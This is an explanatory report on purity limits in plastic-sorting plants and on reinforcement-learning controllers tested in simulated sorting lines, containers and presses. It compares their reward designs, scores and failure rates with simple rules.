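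The reserve lets a container stay within its purity limit for a while after the line is overloaded. Suppose the two-stage line processes 1,000 kg per hour at low load and 1,500 kg per hour at high load, and both products have a purity limit of 94%. At low load, product A adds 13.6 kg to its container's reserve every hour. At high load, it uses up 44.1 kg of the reserve every hour. If the container holds 1,000 kg at 96.4% purity, the line can run at high load for 33 minutes before the container falls below the limit. If the line continues at high load for another 33 minutes, it then needs about an hour and three quarters at low load to bring the container back to 94%.

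During the first 33 minutes, a reward based on current container purity may give no warning. In the feed-rate task of Maus and colleagues, the reward would rise, because it grows with throughput and its purity term is highest at the purity limit. Training has to link the later penalty to decisions made many steps earlier.

Purity also changes slowly in a full container. If 50 kg of material at 80% purity falls into a container holding 100 kg at 95%, the purity drops to 90%. In a container holding 2,000 kg at 95%, the same 50 kg lowers it only to 94.6%. The larger container is just as slow to recover, so by the time its purity reading is clearly too low, a lot of material may need correcting.

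Emptying the container resets the reserve to zero. The next batch alone determines the purity, so a load that would have been harmless a minute earlier can put the new container below its limit. Any unused reserve leaves with the bale, a loss refiners call "giveaway". Seiver and Stefurak, in *Strategies for Achieving Optimal Gasoline Blending*, cite a 2010 industry estimate that the gap in gasoline giveaway between the average refiner and the best quarter of refiners was worth more than $0.55 a barrel. Emptying also removes a shortfall from the container, but the bale is still off-specification. If the reward depends only on the containers' current contents, a controller that also decides when to empty them can earn more by emptying a dirty one.

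### Why the controller needs to know the amount collected

A controller that receives only purity readings, like the one in the feed-rate task, cannot calculate how much reserve it has. At 95% purity and a 94% limit, a container holding 100 kg has a reserve of 1 kg, while one holding 2,000 kg has 20 kg. A policy suited to the nearly empty container wastes capacity later, and one suited to the full container is too risky at the start.

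The amount still to come matters as well. Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Gasoline Blending Optimization*, convert the limit on a finished tank of petrol into a moving limit on the flow entering it. For a sorting container that will be emptied at mass M_end, the purity that the remaining material must average is

required purity = (θ·M_end − P·M) / (M_end − M)

The table applies this to an illustrative container that will be emptied at 2,000 kg, with a limit of 94%.

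| Collected so far | Required from now on if the container is at 95% | Required from now on if the container is at 93% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kg | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 kg | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| 1,500 kg | 91.0% | 97.0% |
| 1,900 kg | 75.0% | Impossible (113%) |

When a container is a quarter full, it hardly matters if its average purity is one percentage point above or below the limit. When it is nearly full, being one point above the limit leaves room for very poor material, while a one-point shortfall cannot be repaired. The container in the earlier repair example held 1,200 kg at 92.5%. If it had to be emptied at 2,000 kg, the 900 kg at 96% needed for the repair would not fit, and the last 800 kg would have to average 96.25%.

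Huang and colleagues give their learned controller the estimated quality of the petrol in the tank, its volume and the moving limits. In the five-container line that Maus and colleagues simulated, the sorting controller receives each container's distance from its purity limit but not the fill levels, which go to a separate controller that runs the presses. A controller could in principle infer the amount in a container from how quickly purity changes, but it would need a memory of earlier readings and an estimate of how much each batch had added. Adding the fill level to its inputs is much easier, since a plant needs that measurement anyway to prevent overflows.

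### A limit on every moment or on the finished bale

A plant can require every kilogram that leaves the sorter to meet the purity limit, or only the finished bale as a whole. Meeting the first requirement guarantees meeting the second, but the two can permit different loads.

Suppose the two-stage line can run only at 1,000 or 1,500 kg per hour. If purity must be at least 94% at every moment, the line must stay at the lower rate, because both products fail at the higher one. If the limit applies only to the finished bale, the line can run at the higher rate for about 14 minutes of each hour, which raises average throughput by 12%. Product B alone would allow about 26 minutes, but both products depend on the same feed rate, so the line is held to the 14 minutes that product A allows.

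This advantage can disappear if the operator can choose any load between the two settings and the feed never changes. When purity falls linearly as output rises, the best policy under either limit is a steady load that gives exactly 94% purity.

The limits differ again when the feed varies. In another illustrative case, an hour of clean feed is followed by an hour of dirty feed. At very light load, purity is 99% for clean feed and 96% for dirty feed, and it drops one percentage point for every 100 kg of product per hour. The table shows the highest output each limit allows.

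| | Clean hour | Dirty hour | Both hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at every moment | 500 kg at 94.0% | 200 kg at 94.0% | 700 kg at 94.0% |
| Limit on the finished bale | 440 kg at 94.6% | 290 kg at 93.1% | 730 kg at 94.0% |

The finished-bale limit allows about 4% more product than the momentary limit, but only if the line runs more slowly in the clean hour than the momentary limit permits. At the clean hour's 500 kg per hour, an extra kilogram lowers the purity of a lot of other material and uses 0.05 kg of reserve, compared with 0.02 kg in the dirty hour at 200 kg per hour. The gain is larger if some feed cannot reach 94% at any load, since a momentary limit would then stop the line. If the dirty hour comes first, the controller has to let the container's purity fall to 93.1% and rely on cleaner feed arriving before the press closes.

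Refineries have worked with finished-batch limits for decades. In *MODERN FUEL BLENDING-1 BLENDING TECHNOLOGY KEY TO MAKING NEW GASOLINES*, Serpemen, Wenzel and Hubel (1991) describe a system used at a refinery in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, since 1987. Every six minutes it recalculated the accumulated octane rating of the product tank, including petrol left over from before. In the batch they show, the tank had to reach its specification by 60% of the final volume, and the system made its larger corrections after that. Before the system was installed, half of the batches needed a second blending and 17% a further one. Afterwards, none needed reblending, but the system also added online analysers and an optimiser, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to tracking the tank's octane rating. The engineers worked for the refinery's part-owner and its technology company.

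Seiver and Stefurak point out that a refinery blending petrol straight into a pipeline has no buffer in which to correct a mistake. Blending in a tank allows a correction, but in their example it takes 15% longer to deliver the same volume. Operators also aim above the specification when they correct a blend, because they have time for only one correction.

A purity limit on finished bales is riskier for waste than for petrol, partly because the material in a sorting container isn't mixed. Suppose a container holds enough for two bales, and one half is 96% pure and the other 92%. The average is 94%, but the press may turn the halves into separate bales, and the 92% bale could then fail a limit that the average meets. A controller would therefore have to track purity for each bale's worth of material.

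The other problem is measurement error. A camera that always reads purity one percentage point too high overstates the wanted plastic in the container by 10 kg per tonne. At a true purity of 94%, the controller would calculate a reserve of 20 kg in a 2,000 kg container and could use all of it.

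## Simulated sorting lines: learned controllers against simple rules

The purity that results from a chosen load can be calculated, but a controller has to choose the load before it knows what the next batches will contain. A group at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany has built a series of simulated sorting lines to test how well reinforcement learning handles such choices. Its four studies, published between March 2025 and March 2026, all compare learned controllers with simple rules. In the October 2025 study, the rules beat every learned controller. In the March 2026 study, a learned controller clearly beat the rules, but only after it had copied solutions from a separate search program.

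### Belt speeds and sorting modes

In the basic version of *SortingEnv*, the first simulator in the series, the controller can only choose among stepped belt speeds. Maus and colleagues designed the advanced version to represent a plant that has bought better equipment, so it adds sorting modes and gives the controller more detail about the mix of materials.

Engineers can adapt a rule-based controller to such an upgrade by adding a rule about the new sensor. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so they normally have to enlarge it and train it again. *SortingEnv* lets researchers study how well a trained controller carries over from the old equipment to the new.

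The study compared a rule-based controller with three learning algorithms: PPO, A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic) and DQN (Deep Q-Network). Like PPO, A2C makes successful actions more likely, but it lacks PPO's limit on the size of each update. DQN learns to predict how much reward each available action will eventually bring, then picks the action with the highest prediction. It therefore needs a short list of actions to compare, which suits belt speeds that change in fixed steps but not a feed rate that can take any value.

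All three algorithms start with nearly random behaviour and may need many runs to find a good sequence of decisions. In *Leveraging Genetic Algorithms for Efficient Demonstration Generation in Real-World Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) used a genetic algorithm to supply good sequences. The genetic algorithm tests a collection of action sequences in the simulator, keeps the best, combines parts of them, makes random changes and tests again. Each sequence was a list of choices between two sensor settings.

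They also compared the results with a brute-force search, which tries possible sequences of choices one after another. This soon becomes impractical, because 20 choices between two settings make about a million sequences, and 50 make more than a thousand trillion.

DQN and PPO need different ways of learning from these demonstrations. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that can come from any source, so Maus and colleagues added the demonstrations to the buffer. PPO learns from fresh runs of its current policy, so they used the demonstrations to give it a better starting policy. The PPO controllers that started this way earned more reward than those with standard training.

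### Sorting and pressing together

In their October 2025 benchmark, Maus and colleagues combined the sorter with the containers and presses from ContainerGym, an earlier simulation of a plant's last stage. They wanted to know whether one learned controller should run the whole line or two should each run part of it.

| Controller | What it decides | Possible actions | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Which of two sorting modes to use | 2 | 13, including belt load, mix of materials, sorting accuracies and each container's distance from its purity limit |
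| Pressing | Which of five containers to empty into which of two presses, or to wait | 11 | 16, including fill levels, material in the sorter and press timers |
| Combined | Both | 22 | All 29 |

The sorting controller earned a reward at every step for the purity of the containers. The pressing controller earned a continuous reward for keeping the containers well filled, to encourage throughput, and a second reward whenever it started a press. This second reward was highest for a whole number of bales, lower for fractions such as one and a half, and included a bonus for pressing several full bales at once. The combined controller received the plain sum of the sorting and pressing rewards.

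The researchers trained each controller with PPO for 100,000 steps, or about 500 runs of up to 200 steps each. For the pair, they trained the sorting controller first, then kept it fixed while they trained the pressing controller. If both had learned at once, each would have had to adapt to the other's changing behaviour. The final comparison used 200-step runs on ten test seeds not used in training, scored by total reward.

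The researchers mainly compared two ways of handling invalid actions, such as sending a container to a press that is already working. In half the training runs, the simulator ignored an invalid action and the controller lost its turn. In the other half, the researchers used action masking, which sets the probability of every invalid action to zero before the controller chooses.

When one press is busy and the other is free, five of the 11 pressing actions do nothing, so an untrained controller that chooses evenly among all 11 misses many chances to use the free press. When both presses are busy, every action has the same effect as waiting, so differences in reward at those steps are noise to the pressing controller.

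Without masking, every learned controller had a clearly negative score. They all beat random choice but scored far below the rules, which had a high positive score. The pair of specialised controllers did best among the learned ones, followed by the learned sorter with a rule-based presser and then the combined controller. With masking, all the learned controllers improved greatly but still scored below the rules. The combined controller scored slightly higher than the specialised pair.

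Invalid actions cannot explain the whole gap, however. The learned sorter with the rule-based presser differs from the fully rule-based system only in how it chooses between two sorting modes, and the paper mentions no situation in which either mode is invalid. Yet its score was also clearly negative without masking and much better with it. Each result came from a single training seed, so luck in training may account for part of the difference. Repeating the training with other seeds would show how much, since the ten test seeds only measure how a trained controller performs on different feeds.

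The winning rules favour the most abundant material and the fullest container. Maus and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may suit their simulator unusually well, since each sorting mode is designed to help one group of materials. They also note that 100,000 steps is a short training period. The result does not show that such rules would beat learned controllers on a more complicated line, where nobody knows the best rule in advance.

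*LineFlow* (Müller, 2025) compared learned controllers with known optimal solutions on simulated production lines. The controllers came close to the optimum in simple, well-understood cases but had serious difficulties on complex lines of industrial scale. That leaves a fairly narrow range of lines where learned controllers could help, those too complicated for an obvious rule but simple enough for training to succeed.

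### One failed container among four good ones

The sorting reward in the October 2025 benchmark has a weakness that would matter in a plant even if the learned controller had won. At each step, the simulator calculates how far each of the five containers is above or below its purity limit and takes the average. It then scales this average and passes it through the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the reward between −1 and +1:

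r = tanh(k · average of (pᵢ − θᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the purity of container i, θᵢ is its limit and k is a scaling constant. Suppose four containers are three percentage points above their limits and one is ten points below. The average is (4 × 3 − 10)/5 = +0.4 points, so the reward is positive. It would be the same if all five containers were 0.4 points above their limits and every bale were saleable.

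Training can make this worse. If changing the sorting mode raises purity by one point in each of four containers and lowers it by three in the fifth, the average rises by 0.2 points. The controller then gets a higher reward for changing mode, even if the fifth container is already below its limit. A buyer of the fifth product doesn't benefit from extra purity in the other four.

Applying tanh to each container before averaging would not solve the problem. If five points of deviation correspond to tanh(1), the four good containers would score 0.54 each and the bad one −0.96. The average would be +0.24, higher than the +0.08 from averaging first, because tanh flattens out and limits the penalty for a severe failure. A reward based on the worst container would be −0.96. Alternatively, giving no credit for purity above the limit would make the average deviation −2 points and the reward about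 −0.38.

The controller's inputs include the deviation of every container, which is the information needed to avoid the failure, but this information is lost in the reward. The pressing reward depends on the number of bales and the fill levels but not on purity, so a contaminated container that holds exactly two bales' worth of material receives the full bonus. The simulator's dashboard displays the quality of every bale, but the study ranks the controllers by total reward.

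### Setting the feed rate

The March 2026 benchmark is the feed-rate task, which has no presses or sorting modes. Maus and colleagues tested each controller in 100-step runs on seeds 0 to 19. The training and demonstration runs used other seeds.

The reward at each step adds a throughput term, which rises from −0.25 at zero feed to +0.25 at full feed, to a purity term f for each product. At the purity limit f is 0.25, and it falls to zero at perfect purity. Below the limit, f is easier to interpret when written with the shortfall s = (θ − p)/θ, which is the gap between the purity p and its limit θ as a share of the limit:

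f = 0.25 − 10.25 · s

The table gives the mean total reward over the 20 test runs. "Best" is the version of a controller that scored highest in the evaluations held every 5,000 training steps, and "final" is the version at the end of training.

| Controller | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Search with foresight (the "oracle") | −8.81 |
| PPO with demonstrations, best | −13.37 |
| PPO with demonstrations, final | −14.87 |
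| Constant 10% feed | −30.01 |
| PPO alone, best | −42.47 |
| Constant 50% feed | −45.96 |
| Rule-based | −46.22 |
| Random feed | −92.49 |
| PPO alone, final | −141.98 |
| Constant full feed | −163.18 |

PPO without demonstrations did poorly. Its best version scored less than four points above the rules, and its final version did worse than choosing the feed at random. Maus and colleagues conclude that it surpasses "naive baselines", but a constant feed of 10%, which uses no measurements, beat both versions and scored 16 points above the rules. Because the rules are weak, this comparison is less demanding than the one in October 2025, and the constant 10% feed is the better baseline for the controller that learned from demonstrations. That controller still beat the constant feed by about 15 to 17 points.

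The best version of PPO alone scored almost 100 points higher than the final version, so continued training made the policy much worse. A plant would install the best version if its engineers could identify it. They would have to choose it using runs other than the final tests, because choosing it on the test runs would inflate its score. The paper does not specify which seeds the evaluations during training used.

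Random feed scored about 47 points lower than a constant feed of 50%. If the random controller drew evenly from the whole range, both fed the same amount on average, and fluctuation caused the entire difference. This agrees with the laboratory curves, in which crowded periods do more harm than quiet periods can make up for. Much of what a controller has to learn in this task may be to avoid changing the feed without good reason.

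### Copying a planner that knows the future

The demonstrations came from CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), a search method for problems with many continuous variables. The genetic algorithm in the July 2025 study chose between only two settings at each step. A feed rate can take any value, and Maus and colleagues thought a genetic search over long sequences of such values would take too much computation.

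CMA-ES optimises the feed at all 100 steps of the run together. In each of up to 30 rounds, it draws 16 candidate schedules from a bell-shaped distribution, tries each in the simulator and compares their total rewards. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the better schedules. It also adjusts the spread and the correlations between steps, so that later candidates vary mainly in directions that have produced better schedules.

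The search uses the same random seed in every trial, so the same material arrives each time. Schedules that happen to slow down before a difficult stretch score better, and the search builds on them. The final schedule is therefore fitted to future material that no real controller could know about. It is useless on any other feed, but it gives a reference score and a set of examples.

The researchers collected 100 such runs of 100 steps each, giving 10,000 pairs of an observation and the feed chosen in response. They trained the policy network to reproduce these choices, using ten passes through the full set. This method is called behavioural cloning, and it is supervised learning without a reward. They then continued training the cloned policy with PPO.

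PPO with demonstrations fell 4.6 points short of the oracle, while the best version of PPO alone fell almost 34 points short. PPO with demonstrations was also far more stable, losing only 1.5 points between its best and final versions. Part of its remaining gap is presumably due to the oracle knowing the future, which training cannot provide.

The study gives no score for the cloned policy alone, so readers cannot separate the effect of copying from the effect of the reinforcement learning that followed. PPO added almost nothing if the cloned policy already scored around −15, but it accounted for most of the improvement if the cloned policy scored −40. The difference matters to an engineer deciding whether to use reinforcement learning at all, because a cloned policy is easier to train and does not need a reward once the demonstrations exist.

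The comparison of training computation is also incomplete. Each search can use up to 480 trials (16 × 30) of 100 steps, or 48,000 simulated steps. If each of the 100 demonstrations needed a full search, together they took up to 4.8 million steps, 48 times as many as PPO's training. PPO alone might have done better with that many steps, although its decline over 100,000 steps gives little reason to expect steady progress. Maus and colleagues themselves call for a systematic comparison of the computation required.

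A network trained to copy a planner with foresight cannot reproduce decisions that depend on material it has not yet seen. Suppose two runs have the same recent mixtures and purities, but clean material is about to arrive in one and dirty material in the other. The planner feeds at 60% in the first and 20% in the second. The network receives the same inputs in both, so it learns something close to the average, 40%, which is too low for the clean material and too high for the dirty material. The reinforcement learning stage can correct this, since PPO optimizes the reward the network gets without foresight.

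The oracle's score is not a strict upper bound either, because with 480 trials for 100 unknowns, the search may stop well before it finds the best schedule. More importantly for purity, the oracle maximises the same reward as PPO. If breaking a limit increases that reward, the controller learns to break it from the demonstrations.

### The purity penalty as an exchange rate

Any reward that adds throughput and purity together sets a rate at which the controller can trade one for the other. Within a single step, running at full feed instead of zero feed adds 0.5 to the reward, which offsets a purity shortfall in one stream of 0.5/10.25, or about 4.9% of the limit. With a purity limit of 90%, the two balance when the product is at 85.6%.

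The total penalty is higher because the shortfall persists in the container. Suppose a container holds 20 equal batches at exactly 90% purity and one more arrives at 80%. The container drops to 89.5%, which incurs a penalty of 0.054 per step. If the bad batch came from running at full feed instead of zero, the gain of 0.5 offsets about nine steps of penalty. The overload therefore increases total reward if the controller can restore the container's purity sooner than that.

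In a container holding 100 batches, the same bad batch incurs a penalty of only 0.011 per step, so the gain offsets the penalty for 44 steps. The trade-off therefore favours contamination more as a container fills, although each bad batch adds the same amount of wrong material.

It shifts even further near the end of a run. With 95 batches collected and five steps to go, the total penalty for a bad batch is about 0.06, while the batch still adds up to 0.5 to the reward. CMA-ES maximises the reward over exactly 100 steps, which favours overloading the line in the last few. A real line does not stop after 100 steps, and its operator would have to deal with the contaminated container. The learned controller's inputs do not include time, so if the demonstrations contain such a final burst, it cannot learn to limit the burst to the end and may learn to feed slightly too much in general.

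The purity term peaks at the limit, so a controller that could hold purity perfectly steady would lose nothing by running there. But purity on a real line fluctuates, so how often would a controller that aims for the limit break it?

Consider one stream with a limit of 90%, leave throughput aside and suppose that purity varies randomly around a level that the controller can set. Each percentage point above the limit costs 0.025 in reward, and each point below costs 0.114. Raising the level slightly helps whenever purity is below the limit and hurts whenever it is above. The best level balances the two:

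0.114 · P(below) = 0.025 · P(above)

The probabilities must add up to 1, so P(below) is 0.025/(0.114 + 0.025), or 18%. A controller that maximised this purity term would therefore break the limit in about 18% of steps. This holds for fluctuations of any size, as long as purity does not reach 100%.

Including throughput makes breaches more frequent. If each extra point of purity requires reducing feed by five percentage points, it lowers the reward by another 0.025, and the breach rate that maximizes reward doubles to 36%. The calculation ignores the second stream and treats the steps separately, so it is not a forecast for the simulated line. But it shows that frequent violations can be optimal under the reward, in which case better training would not remove them.

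A steeper penalty lowers the rate, but cutting it from 18% to 1% in the simplified case would require making the penalty below the limit about 22 times as steep. The right steepness also depends on how much throughput is worth and how quickly purity falls with load, so engineers would have to retune it after a change in prices, material or equipment. Removing the decline above the limit would also help, because the controller would then gain only extra throughput from lower purity.

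This reward penalizes small purity breaches only slightly. When a product is 0.1 percentage points below a 90% limit, the reward falls by 0.011 per step, which a feed increase of 2.3 percentage points offsets. A buyer with a strict limit can reject that bale. If buyers instead reduce the price gradually as contamination rises, a sloping penalty is reasonable, and a plant could derive the slope from the price list. It would still have to apply the penalty to finished bales, because the price depends on their purity and not on the purity of a partly filled container.

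### Inferring violations from the scores

Maus and colleagues report total rewards but not how often each controller broke a purity limit. The reward formula provides some of this information. The throughput term is never below −0.25, and neither purity term is negative while both products meet their limits, so a 100-step run without a violation scores at least −25.

Any mean score below −25 shows that at least one of the 20 runs broke a limit. The rules, PPO alone and every constant feed in the table, even the one at 10%, scored below that. The paper does not explain why such a light load fails, but a mixture with little of one material may give an impure product at any load. The rule-based controller scored worse than a compliant line that processed almost nothing would have.

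A score above −25 does not prove compliance with the purity limits. The best controller with demonstrations had a mean score of −13.37, or −0.134 per step. A line could earn that by feeding at 23% of capacity and producing two perfectly pure products, and none of its bales would be rejected. A line could also earn it by running at full feed with both products 4.3% below their limits at every step (about 86% purity for a limit of 90%), but almost none of its bales would sell.

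The same reasoning gives a maximum throughput for a controller that stayed within the purity limits. If no run broke a limit, the purity terms added nothing negative, so the throughput term averaged at most −0.134 and the average feed was at most 23% of nominal capacity. The maximum is 20% for the final version, which scored −14.87, and 32% for the oracle. Each of these controllers therefore either broke a purity limit in some run or left at least two thirds of the line's capacity unused.

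A low feed may be the right answer in this simulator, where even a constant 10% causes violations. But a plant owner would want throughput and violations reported separately. A useful report would give the share of steps below each limit, the largest shortfall and the tonnage of product that met its specification, all of which are easy to record in a simulator. Even then, 20 runs without a violation could not rule out a failure rate of one run in ten.

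### From the simulators to a plant

The simulated lines also leave out much of what makes sorting difficult. The researchers assumed how accuracy falls as load rises, although the laboratory trials found that each machine needs its own curve. A controller trained on the wrong curve could settle on a load that meets the purity limit in simulation but leaves the real product several points below it.

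Testing with new seeds does not reveal this problem, because new seeds change the order and composition of the incoming batches but not how the sorter behaves. It would be more informative to train a controller on one accuracy curve and test it on another, or to let the accuracy decline during a run, as it would when a lens gets dirty. Maus and colleagues state that they did not examine how well their controllers work outside the tested scenario.

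The feed-rate controller also receives the exact purity of both products at every step, without the noise and delay of a real camera. A delay would probably hurt a controller that works close to the purity limit more than one with a wide margin, because the first would keep overfeeding until the reading showed the drop in purity. A delay would not affect the constant 10% feed, which might then rank higher against the learned controllers.

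The results are more useful for comparing training methods than for choosing a controller. Masking and demonstrations both produced large improvements within the same simulator, and both are likely worth trying elsewhere. However, the size of the improvement may not carry over. The ranking of rules and learned controllers may not carry over either, since it already differed between the two benchmarks.

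The *EnSort* project, which funded the October 2025 and March 2026 studies, plans tests in real plants. Its University of Bremen project page describes collecting live data at sorting plants in Vechta and Hamburg and using them to build a digital twin that combines physical models with neural networks. A test phase of several months would follow, with automatic adjustment of equipment settings such as rotational speeds, air flows and paddle movements under operating conditions. The project aims to cut energy use by up to 20% while improving the quality of the sorted material. Neither benchmark includes energy use in its reward, so a controller for these plants would need a different reward as well as a more realistic simulator.

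## Simulated containers, presses and buffers

In the last stage of a sorting plant, the controller decides when to empty each container into a press. Waiting lets the press make several bales in one go, but the container may overflow if the press is busy when it should be emptied. The simulations of this stage track volumes but not purity. They are still relevant to purity limits because the controller faces a similar difficulty. Its mistakes build up slowly in a container, and the penalty comes hours after the decision that caused it.

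### ContainerGym

For ContainerGym (2023), Pendyala and colleagues estimated the parameters from data recorded at the real plant. They simplified the plant by modelling one type of press instead of two and leaving out downtime and minor delays. At each step, the controller observes the volume in every container and the time until each press is free, then empties one container or does nothing.

The containers fill at random. If a container holds volume v, its volume one step later is

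v_next = max(0, v + α + ε)

where α is the container's average inflow per step and ε is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The press needs a fixed start-up time plus a set time per bale, so two small emptyings take longer than one large emptying that makes the same number of bales.

Doing nothing earns no reward. Trying to empty a container when no press is free costs 0.1. An overflow, at 40 units of volume, costs 1 and ends the run. A successful emptying earns

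r = −0.1 + Σ (hᵢ + 0.1) · exp(−(v − vᵢ)² / (2wᵢ²))

Each vᵢ is an ideal volume, equal to a whole number of bales, and the reward has a peak of height hᵢ and width wᵢ around it. Emptying a container at the best ideal volume gives a reward of 1, emptying at a smaller ideal volume gives less, and emptying far from every peak gives about −0.1.

The team trained PPO, DQN and TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization, a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far each update can change the policy). They varied the number of containers and presses and trained each algorithm with 15 random seeds. The table gives test scores over 20 simulated hours for controllers trained to decide every 120 seconds, with the best seed's score first and the median second.

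| Containers / presses | PPO | TRPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 2 | 51.4 / 49.8 | 38.3 / 16.9 | 43.0 / 7.9 |
| 5 / 5 | 50.4 / 47.2 | 47.4 / 5.4 | 43.3 / 8.6 |
| 11 / 2 | 54.3 / 49.6 | 45.8 / 32.1 | 72.2 / 24.1 |
| 11 / 11 | 47.8 / 42.4 | 50.6 / 34.3 | 29.1 / 13.2 |

DQN achieved the highest score of all, but its median seed reached only a third of that. PPO was much steadier.

The controllers had trouble with waiting, even when they did not have to share a press. Extra presses can only make the task easier, and with one press per container, the obvious best policy is to empty each container when it reaches its best volume. None of the algorithms learned this. With 11 containers and 11 presses, PPO emptied the slow-filling containers too early, and every test run of the best DQN policy ended in an overflow.

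Discounting probably explains part of this. Some containers take up to five hours to reach their ideal volume, or 300 steps of 60 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common default, a reward 300 steps away counts for 5% of its value, so a poor emptying worth 0.1 now can count for more than a perfect one worth 1 later. With 120-second steps, the wait is 150 steps and the perfect emptying counts for 22% of its value. PPO did improve with the longer step, and its best score with five containers and two presses rose from 38.6 to 51.4.

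A simple rule that empties the first container to come within one unit of its ideal volume avoided this problem. With 11 containers and 11 presses, it emptied a container in 17% of steps, compared with more than 30% for PPO, and about 90% of its positive rewards were at least 0.75. The rule is weaker when presses are scarce because it never empties a container early to avoid a queue, though the learned controllers didn't do so either.

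### A five-stage curriculum

The 2024 study by Pendyala and colleagues made the simulation more realistic, with 11 containers and two different presses, each of which can take material only from certain containers. The controller had to empty containers at their ideal volumes, use the presses sparingly and avoid overflows. Plain PPO failed to learn all three together. Most of its training runs ended early because a container overflowed, so it collected few examples of containers emptied at the right time.

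The remedy was curriculum learning, which starts with an easy version of a task and adds the difficulties in stages.

| Stage | Training steps | Length of a run | Simulated plant | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 million | 25 steps of 30 s | Steady filling, one press per container | Smooth peak, with extra guidance |
| 2 | 1 million | 25 steps of 30 s | As in stage 1 | Narrow target |
| 3 | 1 million | 25 steps of 30 s | As in stage 1 | Narrow target, small charge per emptying |
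| 4 | 0.5 million | 600 steps of 60 s | Random filling, two presses | Narrow target, policy frozen |
| 5 | 0.5 million | 600 steps of 60 s | As in stage 4 | Narrow target, policy changes slowly |

In the first stage, the researchers chose starting volumes so that at least 8 to 11 of the 25 steps offered a rewarding emptying. Good examples were therefore common from the start. They also rewarded waiting. Every container that the controller leaves alone earns

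1 − √((v* − v)/v*)

while its volume v is below the ideal v*, and −0.1 once it is above. A container at half its ideal volume earns 0.29 per step, and one at 90% earns 0.68. The controller no longer has to wait five hours to find out that a filling container is a good thing. The penalty for an overflow also rose from 1 to 30.

The second stage replaces the smooth reward peak with a target one unit wide, where the reward is 1 inside and −0.1 outside. The penalty in the third stage discourages needless emptying. In the fourth stage the plant becomes much harder to control and PPO's estimates of future reward are wrong, so the researchers froze the policy and trained only the network that makes those estimates. The policy learned from the realistic plant only in the last stage, for 0.5 million of the 4.5 million steps. After training, they added action masking to rule out emptyings that the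 presses or conveyors could not handle.

The curriculum controller was compared with PPO trained only to hit the ideal volumes, and with a hand-written rule close to the plant's semi-automated policy. The rule empties containers at their ideal volumes when it can and makes an emergency emptying at 37 units. The curriculum controller emptied containers 56 times, against 62 for the rule. On average it came about a fifth closer to the ideal volumes, and it used the presses 12% less.

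However, the curriculum controller was less safe than the rule. It exceeded the 40-unit limit in 1.7% of its actions, compared with 27.11% for the volume-only PPO controller and none for the rule. If the percentage refers to emptyings, 1.7% of 56 is about one overflow per ten-hour run, though the paper's abstract calls the rate "near-zero". Each overflow stops the plant, and few operators would accept that to save 12% of press time. These figures also come from the best of 15 training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

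The drop from 27.11% to 1.7% can't be attributed to the curriculum alone, because the two PPO controllers also had different rewards and the study mentions masking only for the curriculum controller. Training with the new rewards but without the stages would separate the effects.

### Predicting a queue at the press

Even after the curriculum, the controller did not predict that two containers might need the same press, so Pendyala and Glasmachers (2025) added a separate prediction model in *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning*. Their simulated plant has one press and 7 to 12 containers. Each container has two ideal volumes. The higher one, around 60–75% of capacity, earns more. The lower one, around 30–40%, is a fallback when waiting would be risky.

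The first controller was trained using PPO with a three-stage curriculum. The curriculum first rewarded emptying a container only at the higher ideal volume, then at both ideal volumes, and finally only within one unit of either. The controller learned to wait but still ran into "collisions", steps when at least two containers are near or above their ideal volumes while the press is busy.

To predict collisions, Pendyala and Glasmachers simulated pairs of containers two million times with random fill rates and recorded when both came near their ideal volumes while the press was occupied. They used these records to train a classifier made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The classifier estimates the probability of a collision from the two volumes, their distances from the ideal volumes, and the average and variability of both fill rates. It can also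 use recent volumes.

While the plant runs, the decision takes four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action. If it proposes to empty a container, the system does so.
2. If it proposes to do nothing, the classifier estimates the risk for every pair of containers. With 12 containers there are 66 pairs.
3. The system picks the container with the highest risk among those already close to their ideal volume.
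4. If that risk exceeds a set threshold, the system empties the container. Otherwise it waits.

The learned controller does not change, and the heavy computation happens in advance. But the model can only replace a decision to wait with a decision to empty, so it cannot stop the controller from occupying the press with one container just before a more urgent one needs it. The classifier's listed inputs also leave out how long the press will stay busy, and a model that considers containers in pairs can miss a queue of three.

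Each run had 600 one-minute steps. The table shows the median of 15 training runs, first without the collision model and then with it.

| Containers | Steps with a collision | Emptyings at the higher volume for each one at the lower | Emptyings per container |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 81.6 → 34.4 | 18.6 → 0.8 | 19.6 → 24.4 |
| 8 | 98.6 → 80.6 | 14.0 → 2.9 | 18.8 → 20.9 |
| 9 | 153.4 → 117.0 | 19.6 → 3.3 | 18.3 → 21.4 |
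| 10 | 189.8 → 145.4 | 11.7 → 3.1 | 19.1 → 20.7 |
| 11 | 156.4 → 148.4 | 6.7 → 2.9 | 20.3 → 21.7 |
| 12 | 195.8 → 175.6 | 2.6 → 2.4 | 22.1 → 22.1 |

With seven containers, the model cut collisions by 58%, but the controller now emptied containers at the lower volume more than half the time, after previously emptying almost all of them at the higher one. It also emptied each container about a quarter more often, and every emptying adds a start-up and a trip along the conveyor. With 12 containers, the model changed almost nothing, presumably because the press was nearly always busy and couldn't take material from an early emptying.

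Pendyala and Glasmachers conclude that the method strongly improves results for up to 11 containers per press and that larger plants may need a second press. But at 11 containers, median collisions fell by only 5%. Collisions fell by 36% in the best training run, which they chose because it had the fewest collisions.

The share of emptyings above the safety limit was lower with the model at every plant size, though the paper shows this only in a chart, without percentages. The limit differs from the one in 2024, so these shares cannot be compared with the earlier 1.7%. The new limit is five units above a container's higher ideal volume. For an ideal volume at 60–75% of capacity, that is 29 to 35 units, well below the 40 at which a container overflows, so fewer violations mean fewer close calls.

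Total volume processed stayed about the same or rose. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because material enters the containers at the same rate whatever the controller does, so any controller that prevents overflows must process nearly all of it over a long run. Press time and energy per tonne would better measure how the extra emptyings affect efficiency.

### Production lines with known optimal solutions

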